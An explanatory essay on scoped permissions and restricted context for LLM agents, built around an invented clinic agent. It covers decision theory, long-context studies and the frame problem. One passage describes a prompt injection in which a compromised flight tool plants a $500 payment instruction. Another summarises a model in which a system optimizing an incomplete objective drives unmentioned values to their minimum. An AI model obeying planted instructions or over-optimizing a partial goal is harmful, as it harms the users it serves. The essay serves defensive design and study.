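# Scoped permissions and restricted context for LLM agents: what happens when a needed fact or tool is left out

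## What an LLM agent sees and does, and why designers limit it

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, reading text, calling tools and acting on what the tools return. Companies use such agents to write software, file expense claims and handle customer requests. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits on both. Designers set those limits mostly to contain attacks, protect private data and keep the agent on its task. But a limit occasionally hides the fact that makes an action dangerous, or removes the tool that would have been the safe choice.

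### One pass through the loop

Consider a medical clinic whose agent renews repeat prescriptions. The clinic is invented, but its agent works the way real ones do: Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out much the same steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A patient writes in to ask for more of the usual tablets, and then:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next decision. Here that means the clinic's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the patient's message.
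2. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a lookup of this patient's prescription list.
3. The harness checks the request against its rules and, if they allow it, runs the tool. The model never touches the database itself.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model writes a final message instead of another tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and each one adds to the text.

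The model keeps no memory of its own between calls. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only the context to work from, so the context determines its view, the part of the situation that it can take into account. The context may include a description of the agent's limits. Codex, for example, starts with a message about its sandbox (a walled-off environment for running commands) that lists the folders the agent may write to, describes its network access and explains when to ask the user for permission. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own rules, which the context might not describe.

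### Limits on seeing and limits on acting

The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (pieces of words). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats it as a hard limit of the architecture, meaning the model cannot process a longer input. When the text gets close to that limit, the harness has to drop or shorten some of it. Codex replaces the older conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Some harnesses just cut text, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a harness may silently shorten messages that exceed its own separate limit.

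Designers can also choose to add further limits. With retrieval, the harness searches a large store and copies only the best-matching passages into the context, so a passage that ranks low is left out. With redaction, the harness blanks out names, numbers or whole fields. A designer can also split the work between isolated contexts. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a long-lived agent that holds the user's profile and a new, short-lived agent for each task. A filter controls which data the short-lived agent receives, and that agent ends when its task does.

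Limits on what the agent can do apply at the third step of the loop. The tool list determines which tools the model can call. Argument rules restrict how each tool can be used, so the clinic's agent might be able to renew an existing prescription for up to three months but never start a new one. Credentials are the accounts and keys that the tools log in with, and the database checks their permissions regardless of what the model writes. A sandbox confines any code the agent runs. The permitted tools, data and operations make up the agent's permission scope.

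In practice, limits on what an agent sees and limits on what it does overlap, because an agent gets most of its information by acting. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tested six models that started with no patient chart in their context. Their only tool opened any of ten sections of the chart, including medications and laboratory results, and they called it seven or eight times per case. In such a system, a rule on the tool's argument can block access to the laboratory section, so a restriction on the agent's actions also makes it decide without those results.

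### Least privilege

Most of these restrictions apply the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interfere with one another, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

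A developer can work out once what access an ordinary program needs, because the program does a fixed job. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent has no fixed job. In their example, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the minimum access changes. The harness therefore has to work out the agent's permissions from a plain-language request, often before anyone knows what the work will turn up. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this an open research problem, and they acknowledge that more access tends to make agents better at their tasks.

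### Why designers accept the loss

Prompt injection is the most pressing reason to restrict an agent. In this attack, someone plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns its results with an added instruction to authorize a $500 payment. The agent might obey if it has a payment tool, but it can't make the payment without one.

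Models have become better at ignoring such notes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But training only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a gate correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%, whereas a rule in the harness holds on every attempt. They also describe eleven real attacks on agents and list a breach of least privilege among the causes of several, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot and the coding tool Cursor. Designers also can't just train models to ignore every instruction they read, because some are useful. When an agent opens a GitLab issue, finds that it depends on a second one and summarizes both, it is following a new instruction from its material, and the user probably wants it to.

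Privacy is a reason to limit an agent's context even when there is no attacker, because data that never enters the context can't leak from it. Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy as the ability to decide "whether, when, and to whom" personal information is released. An agent with a patient's full record in its context can put a detail from it into an email, or pass it to an outside service, because the detail looked useful. Agents that keep memories can also bring up sensitive facts from an earlier session.

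Long contexts also cost more money, because developers charge by the token and each pass sends the whole context again. Suppose every tool result adds 2,000 tokens. Fifty passes then send 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, about 2.55 million, although the final context holds only 100,000. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens, at which this job costs about $25. Caching, which reuses earlier computation on unchanged text, greatly reduces the cost. Bolin notes that it works only while the beginning of the context stays exactly the same, and that changing the tool list partway through breaks it. Designers therefore have a financial motive to fix an agent's tools at the start.

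A smaller window saves money too. In one *CTXAgent* (2026) comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 worked through the same long session with a window of a million tokens and with one of 200,000. It succeeded on 96.6% of the scored turns both times, but the session cost $17.04 with the larger window and $7.20 with the smaller one. Tool descriptions also take up room. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) counted over 166,000 tokens for the descriptions of 120 networking tools with some Qwen models. As the descriptions filled more of the context, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

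### Accuracy and surplus text

That last figure fits a wider pattern that researchers call context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 open models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and all 26 did worse with the longer input. Most also invented more answers. GLM 4.5 Air, one of the better models, made up answers to 3.4% of the test's trick questions at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000.

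The newest models have closed much of the gap, at least for finding things. OpenAI uses a test that hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. OpenAI gives these scores for two of its 2026 models:

| Length of text (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points when the text roughly doubled, and its successor lost fewer than four.

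The kind of surplus text seems to matter more than the amount. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) padded the input of five small open models with neutral filler, and four of them stayed at 97% accuracy or above. Adding a single sentence that gave a rival value for the fact in question multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. These models are tiny by current standards, so the multiples may not carry over to larger ones. But a patient's record is full of rival values, such as last year's dose beside this year's, or a stopped drug beside its replacement. Questions that draw on several passages also appear more fragile. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found a marked decline on HotpotQA, which tests such questions, and little on SQuAD, where one passage holds the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by that model's developers, found that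 irrelevant documents cut the model's factual scores by 30 to 40%, and that training on similar examples reduced the drop to 10%.

Two studies of whole agents found opposite effects from shortening the context. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, had GPT-5 enter hotel bills line by line into Microsoft's accounting software. With its full history in the context, the agent completed 71.0% of the bills. With only the last five tool calls, it completed 79.0%, using little more than a third of the tokens. Adding a short summary of the most recently dropped calls raised completion to 91.6%. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that with a shortened context, success fell faster as the number of steps grew.

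The results probably differ because the studies removed different kinds of text. The hotel agent lost mostly outdated snapshots of a form, while Mittal believes the other agents lost their own earlier reasoning, which later steps depended on. Cutting text therefore helps if the text is stale or misleading, but someone has to know that in advance. If models keep improving at the present rate, accuracy will also become a weaker reason to keep contexts small. The injection and privacy reasons don't depend on a model's reading ability in the same way, and they are the ones that apply to medical records.

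### The missing laboratory result

The clinic's agent may read the prescription list and issue renewals, but it may not read laboratory results. This scope is reasonable because the results are sensitive, the agent reads messages that anyone could have written, and most renewals don't require a blood test.

For a few patients, a test result makes renewing a prescription dangerous. One patient takes a blood-pressure tablet that raises potassium, and last week's test showed that her potassium was already far too high. A pharmacist who had her chart open would stop and call a doctor. The agent sees only a valid prescription, a renewal date that is due and a request that matches both. It sees the same things for the next patient, who needs the same tablets and should have them, so it renews both prescriptions. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent followed every rule and made no mistake about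 the information it had. Even if the agent suspected a problem, it could pass the request to a doctor only if the designer had given it a tool for that.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that too little access is a better error than too much. If a designer makes a mistake in a system that grants access only by explicit permission, the system tends to refuse something it should have allowed. They called that a safe situation because people quickly notice it. A program that cannot open its file stops and its user complains, but the clinic's agent has enough access to finish the job as the designer described it. The renewal goes out on time, and the patient has no reason to complain until she is ill.

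How much access an agent should have under least privilege depends on how its job is defined. An agent that sees only the prescription list has all it needs to renew prescriptions, but its scope is too small if it must also judge whether renewal is still safe. The designer couldn't have learned this from the list alone. Opening the whole chart would bring back every risk that the limit was there to contain. This leaves open when a sensible limit leads to an unsafe act, and whether a designer can tell beforehand.

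## When a missing fact changes the safe action

Most of what an agent can't see doesn't affect what it should do. The clinic's agent doesn't need patients' shoe sizes to handle renewals, but it does need the potassium result, because that changes whether renewing is safe. We can define this difference exactly with decision theory, and small changes extend the definition to missing tools.

### Situations, views and acceptable actions

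The analysis starts with a list of the situations the agent could be in, each described in full, including the parts the agent can't see. Some of these situations look the same to the agent, as the clinic's two patients did. Decision theorists call the division of situations into groups that look the same an information partition. The definitions here adapt that idea by adding the actions that the agent's tools allow and a test of which actions are acceptable in each situation.

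A missing fact is a decisive feature if learning it would change which actions are acceptable. A view is sufficient if, in every group of situations that look the same to the agent, at least one available action is acceptable in all of them. Formally, let v(s) be what the agent sees in situation s, and let G(s) be the set of available actions that are acceptable in s. The view is sufficient if, for every possible observation w, the sets G(s) for all situations with v(s) = w share at least one action.

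Suppose the clinic's agent can renew a prescription, refuse it, or refer the request to a doctor:

| Action | Patient with normal potassium | Patient with high potassium |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Refuse | Unacceptable, because she runs out of tablets | Acceptable, because she stops taking them |
| Refer to a doctor | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The potassium result is decisive because renewing is fine for one patient and dangerous for the other. The agent's view is still sufficient because it can refer both patients to a doctor. If the designer removes the referral tool to keep the agent from flooding doctors with requests, the agent can only renew, which is wrong for one patient, or refuse, which is wrong for the other. Its view is now insufficient, even though it contains the same information, and a more capable model would do no better. A designer who reviews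 only the agent's information would miss this problem.

Whether a fact is decisive also depends on what else the agent knows. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which software can calculate how much each missing fact matters. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles, and its records lack a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. An agent with only the records loses nothing by not knowing the rule. Once it has learned the day's other missing facts, even the safest plan made without the rule can fall 14% short of the best one. The shortfall from not knowing about one vehicle's early return time instead shrinks, from 35% when the agent has only the records to 0.7% when it knows the other facts. Someone who checked each fact separately against the records would have dropped the ride limit as irrelevant.

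Learning an unfavorable fact doesn't always change the best action either. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged. The true price of maltose does change the best blend.

Tang and colleagues then gave the tasks to four leading models, which could question a simulated operator who knew the missing facts. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98% of tasks, compared with 5 to 28% when the models had every fact from the start. Their questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32 to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

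### What the missing result costs

Suppose the clinic's agent handles 1,000 renewals and 20 of them are dangerous. Each dangerous renewal that goes through causes 100 units of harm, each referral takes 1 unit of a doctor's time, and everything else counts as zero. The right-hand column shows the same clinic with only 5 dangerous renewals.

| Policy | Total cost, 20 dangerous | Total cost, 5 dangerous |
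|---|---|---|
| Renew everything | 2,000 | 500 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| See the results and refer the dangerous cases | 20 | 5 |
| See only a yes/no warning flag and refer the flagged cases | 20 | 5 |

With 20 dangerous cases and no results, the agent does best to refer everyone, for a loss of 1,000. With the results, the loss falls to 20. The difference of 980 is the value of the information, which is how much it improves the best outcome the agent can expect. The yes-or-no flag is worth just as much because it settles the agent's only decision. The agent doesn't need the potassium figure or the rest of the chart, but someone has to compute the flag and keep it accurate.

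With 5 dangerous cases among 1,000 prescriptions, renewing everything has half the expected loss of referring everything. An agent that minimizes expected loss will therefore renew all 1,000 and harm five people. An agent under a hard rule never to renew if renewal would be dangerous in any situation matching what it sees will refer all 1,000. It spends 200 units of doctors' time for each harm it prevents, although the clinic counted a harm as equal to 100 units. Neither agent has made an arithmetic mistake, and both would refer everything if more than ten of the 1,000 cases were dangerous.

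The definition of a sufficient view follows the hard rule, since it requires an action that is acceptable in every matching situation, however rare. That seems right when the harm is grave and there is an alternative with little downside. But almost any prescription is dangerous in some conceivable situation, so the designer still has to consider frequency, though less openly, when deciding which situations are likely enough to list.

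Tang and colleagues use minimax regret, a measure that falls between the two. For each plan, they compute the loss if the missing fact holds and the loss if it doesn't, and keep the larger. They then pick the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. The method needs no probabilities, but it accounts for how bad a mistake would be. In the clinic, referring a single request wastes at most 1 unit, so the regret is 1. Without the referral tool, the regret rises to the harm of a wrong renewal or a wrong refusal, whichever is smaller.

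### Why an ideal reasoner always takes free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. The reasoner must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Act j has utility uᵢⱼ if hypothesis i holds. Before choosing, the reasoner can run a free test with possible results Eₖ. The expected utilities are:

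- choosing without the test: maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ
- choosing after the test: Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The lines differ only in whether the reasoner picks one act for all results or a separate act for each. Picking separately can't do worse, because the reasoner can still pick the same act every time. It does better unless one act is best for every result.

The clinic's figures follow the same pattern, with costs in place of utilities. The lowest-cost act is to renew for the 980 safe patients, at no cost, and to refer the 20 others, at a cost of 20. A single policy for all 1,000 patients costs at least 1,000. Torsell traces earlier versions of Good's argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

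Getting evidence usually takes some effort, but the same calculation gives the most that the evidence is worth. With 20 dangerous cases, seeing the results is worth up to 0.98 units per renewal to the clinic. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents apply this kind of rule to their questions, interrupting the user only if the expected gain outweighed the bother. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. However, an agent can make this estimate only for information it thinks to ask for.

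Good's proof compares having some evidence with having none, but a designer more often has to choose between two partial views, such as a full chart and a summary of it. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. He showed that this holds whenever the weaker source is a degraded copy of the stronger, but he didn't yet know whether the converse was true in general. Sherman and Stein proved the converse for sources with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

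In the modern version, given in QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, every ideal reasoner does at least as well with source A as with source B exactly when someone could produce B from A by adding randomness. Economists call B a garbling of A. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent decision making* that any function of the full information is a garbling of it, so leaving things out counts too. They use the result to show that votes and debates among several models can't beat the models' pooled information. The same proof covers a summary, a redacted chart or a warning flag, if it is made from the chart alone.

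For an ideal reader, then, a summary is never better than the original. It may be just as good for a particular job, as the flag is at the clinic, but the flag would be worse if the agent also had to choose a dose. Many pairs of views have no overall ranking. For example, a view with laboratory results but no medication list is better for some decisions and worse for others than a view with the list but no results. A designer can't use Blackwell's theorem to choose between those two views without first specifying the job.

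### When more information makes the decision worse

Good's result depends on an ideal reasoner, and Skyrms describes the requirements in *The Value of Knowledge*. Checking a fact must not change it. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The reasoner must also revise its beliefs correctly, choose the best act given those beliefs, and know beforehand that it will do both. A prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of every test result is better off without the test. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim about informed decisions.

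LLM agents don't reliably meet these conditions. Suppose the clinic gives its agent the full records, and the agent correctly refers the 20 dangerous cases but is misled by something in the record in 5 others. For example, an old note might give a dose that a doctor has since changed, and the agent renews at the old dose, at a cost of 300 each time. The total is now 20 + 5 × 300 = 1,520, which is better than renewing everything blindly but worse than referring everyone without opening the records. With three misleading records, the total would be 920, slightly better than referring everyone, but a fourth would raise it to 1,220 and make it worse.

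Tests on real records suggest that models do lose accuracy this way. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, put 1,500 multiple-choice decisions from 976 pregnancies to 17 models. Each model answered with only the relevant evidence, with the patient's full history up to that day, and with only that day's records. These are the accuracy figures for four of them:

| Model | Relevant evidence only | Full history | Same-day records |
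|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1% | 68.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 75.5% | 59.8% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0% | 41.3% | 48.1% |

All 17 models did best with the relevant evidence alone, and 14 did worst with the same-day records, which often lack facts from earlier visits. The full history contained all the relevant evidence, so an ideal reader would have done at least as well with it. The models' accuracy also fell as the histories got longer. Part of the gap exists because the researchers had already picked out the relevant evidence, which a clinic would have to do itself. The models were small or fast, and the strongest current models would probably lose less accuracy with the full history.

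Irrelevant medical language can lower a model's accuracy even in short texts. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by up to 17.9% when exam questions included statements about unrelated health conditions or clinical words used in a non-clinical sense. Neither extra medical training nor letting the models look things up solved the problem.

Information can leave a reader worse off if the reader overreacts to it. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which a gamble wins 20 or loses 30, with both outcomes equally likely at first. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. A weak signal then raises the true chance to 56.25%, so a correct reasoner still declines. A reader that overreacts puts the chance at 62.5%, takes the gamble and loses 1.875 on average. Without the signal, it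 would have declined and lost nothing.

Whitmeyer points out that overreaction can cause any amount of loss if the stakes are high enough. A reader that underreacts can't end up worse off than with no information, although it may do worse with a richer source than with a poorer one. Whitmeyer also proves that, among readers who distort the correct belief in a consistent way or not at all, only those who follow Bayes' law never lose from extra information and sometimes gain. LLM agents also react to wording and order, so they have even less of a guarantee. At the clinic, a model that overreacts to a stray note is a bigger risk with the full chart open than one that underreacts to it.

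### The same harm from other causes

An unsafe renewal can have other causes that wider access wouldn't cure:

| What went wrong | At the clinic | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing from the view | The agent can't open the laboratory results | The result, a flag or a referral tool |
| A fact is present but unused | The high result is in the context, and the agent renews anyway | A clearer context or a better model |
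| A fact is false | The database returns another patient's normal result | A check on the source |
| A value is missing from the objective | The agent reads the high result, but its only goal is to clear the queue | A different goal |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw similar distinctions in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which presents a scheme for investigating accidents based on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. Their contextual factors include inaccessible information, false or outdated information, unavailable tools and excessive tool access, so the scheme covers harm from both restrictions and the lack of them. If the agent had the information but overlooked it, they class the failure as a cognitive error.

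Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a user's order history before giving advice. When a rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. The customer can't easily tell whether the agent lacked the history or ignored it. An investigator needs a log of exactly what the model received, and the researchers recommend that developers keep one.

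False facts can be more dangerous than missing ones. If a patient's test result is missing, a cautious agent can still refer the patient, but a false normal result removes its reason to do so. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents often adopted corrupted results from web searches, code runs and other agents. Some did so even when their reasoning showed signs of doubt.

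A value missing from the objective is different from a missing fact, though in both cases the designer left something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the missing value mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tell the system to maximize only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being.

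Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were any higher, the robot could still give up some of it to gain more of a mentioned one. This might do no harm if the lowest value is tolerable.

The second theorem establishes when harm is certain. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) Under this assumption, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness assumption is necessary for this guarantee.

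The robot in this model may know everything about the world, and more information wouldn't help because the robot has no reason to act on it. The clinic's agent, however, could share all the doctors' values and still renew the wrong prescription because it lacks a fact. LLM agents also rarely try to maximize one fixed number, and a model that saw a dangerous potassium result might well stop without being told to.

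Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the person could revise the objective at regular intervals, or that the robot could leave unchanged any attributes the objective doesn't mention. The second remedy may fail if the designer also left those attributes out of what the robot can observe, because the robot can hardly protect an attribute it can't observe.

### Finding blind spots in advance

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studied incomplete views before LLM agents were common. It looked at agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. In its example, a self-driving car trains in a simulator that has no ambulances. On a real road, the car will confidently keep driving when it should pull over for one. More practice in the same simulator won't help, because the car can't distinguish a road with an ambulance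 from a road without one.

They define a blind spot as a state, as the agent sees it, where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. This section's acceptability test comes from that definition. If a view is insufficient, the agent will have a blind spot somewhere however it chooses its actions. If the view is sufficient, at least one way of choosing leaves no blind spots, though the agent may not find it.

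Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked for blind spots using feedback from an overseer who could see the full situation and either corrected the agent or demonstrated the task. A second model learned from this feedback to predict where the agent should ask for help. This worked better than the baseline methods in two simple games. However, although one unacceptable action proves that a blind spot exists, no number of acceptable actions can rule one out, because the next situation that looks the same to the agent may be different. If the clinic tried its agent on 50 random patients, there would be about a 36% chance that none was a dangerous case. With only 5 dangerous cases per thousand, that chance would rise to about 78%.

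The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. A car that can't recognize ambulances can still detect their large size and distinctive color. The clinic's agent can see the name of the drug, so it could learn to ask about every tablet that raises potassium. It couldn't learn when to ask if the dangerous requests looked just like the others.

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a way to infer from an agent's behavior what it fails to see and what it assumes instead. An agent that can't see color may act as if everything were green. Similarly, the clinic's agent acts as if every patient's potassium were normal.

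Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) survey the wider problem of unexpected harm from an agent's incomplete model of the world in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They regard some incompleteness as inevitable in any complex setting, so agents have to learn to recognize and avoid the side effects. Feedback on a blind spot has to come from someone who can see what the agent can't. The test for a sufficient view likewise needs someone to list the relevant situations first, which is difficult for reasons related to what philosophers call the frame problem.

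## Why relevance is hard to settle in advance

A designer who lists the situations an agent might face has to decide which differences between them matter. AI researchers met a version of this difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to describe in logic what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. They called it the frame problem. Philosophers later applied the name to the broader question of how anyone picks out the relevant facts without first going through all the others.

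### From a problem in logic to a problem about relevance

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) describes it as the problem of how to avoid stating everything that an action doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example. A program has one rule for how painting changes an object's color and another for how moving changes its position. A red object is in the house, and the program paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. Using ordinary logic, the program can conclude only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the object changed its color.

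The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its color, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But almost every pair of an action and a property needs such a rule, so a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs nearly 100,000 rules. Researchers wanted to replace these with a single default that a property stays the same unless something indicates that it changed. Classical logic can't express this default, because the default's conclusion must be withdrawn when there is an exception, and in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore built new logics that allow exceptions, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

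Philosophers still haven't settled how a program can tell which facts are relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, but not its record of the room temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot could try to check only the relevant facts, but those depend on its job. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is now bare. Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to an infinite regress, because a program can recognize its job only by picking out relevant features, and that takes a still broader context. Jerry Fodor argued that nothing can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant.

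Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophical versions of the frame problem only superficially related to the original. That seems fair as far as the logic goes, since a default about what stays the same doesn't determine which facts a robot should look at. But the broad, philosophical version is the useful one for permission scopes. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a nonmagical system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context.

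### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), introduces the broad problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is locked in a room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but didn't work out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

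The designers conclude that a robot must also deduce the side effects of its plans, and they build R1D1, the robot-deducer. R1D1 also plans to pull the wagon out, and starts to work through the consequences. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the color of the walls and has begun to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

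So the designers teach their next robot, R2D1, to label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. They find it sitting outside the room and shout at it to do something. The bomb goes off after R2D1 answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences and listing each one as soon as it finds it.

In Dennett's thought experiment about three robots, the first, R1, considered too little. Its successor, R1D1, considered everything in no useful order. The third, R2D1, could tell what was irrelevant, but it had to examine each item to do so, which saved no time. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without going through it first.

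All three robots had the fact that mattered, whereas the clinic's agent can't see the potassium result at all. But a permission scope is one way to do the ignoring that Dennett asks for. The designer decides beforehand what the agent will ignore, so the agent doesn't have to list irrelevant facts as R2D1 did. However, the designer has to make that decision without seeing the situation the agent will face.

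Dennett describes a similar shortcut from early AI. Programmers gave a program outlines of typical situations, called frames or scripts, which specified what it should pay attention to and let it assume everything else was normal. He calls this an attempt "to pre-solve the frame problems the particular agent is likely to encounter". It often worked while events followed the outline. When they didn't, the programs couldn't recover, and a designer had to patch them for each new case. The clinic's scope resembles a script that assumes a normal blood test. Dennett thinks people also plan carelessly, but remember stories of other people's mistakes and check their progress as they go.

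### Small worlds and large ones

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book contains one of the early arguments for free evidence, asked a related question about decisions. His theory requires a complete list of possible states of the world and of what each act would lead to in each state. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of that book, illustrates this with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook has to decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten:

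| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet and a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, the table needs four states instead of two. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number, so 20 unanswered questions about a patient produce over a million possible states.

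Savage called a reduced model like the omelet table a small world. It leaves out distinctions that don't seem to matter, such as the color of the egg. In a small world, a person can follow the proverb "Look before you leap" and choose a response to every contingency in advance. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to try this for a whole life, and beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. People have to decide the rest as it comes up. He couldn't give rules for choosing a small world and suspected that no complete set of rules existed, although he noted that people mostly agree in practice.

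A badly chosen small world can also give wrong answers with no sign that they are wrong. In one of Savage's examples, Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. The cars seem to have fixed values, but the convertible is worth more to Jones if he gets a vacation somewhere warm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gives the vacation a 50% chance, and values the convertible 3 units more than the sedan with the vacation and 1 unit more without it. On average, the convertible is worth 2 units more to him.

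Now offer Jones a ticket that pays the convertible if he gets the vacation and the sedan if he doesn't. It is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units more than the sedan. A lottery ticket with a 75% chance of the convertible and a 25% chance of the sedan is worth 0.75 × 2, which is also 1.5. Jones has no preference between the tickets, so an observer who treats the cars as fixed prizes will conclude that he thinks the vacation 75% likely. Savage derived the general formula. If h is the better prize and g the worse, the apparent probability of an event B is

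P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E is the average value. It equals the true probability only if the gap between the prizes is the same, on average, whether or not B happens.

Jones's choices are consistent, so checking them for contradictions wouldn't reveal the mistake. Savage doubted that people would often be fooled this way, but he found no practical way to test for it without referring to the larger world, and he considered that "ground for caution". He was more confident about an ordinary lottery, because the numbers drawn from a drum don't affect what a car is worth to the winner.

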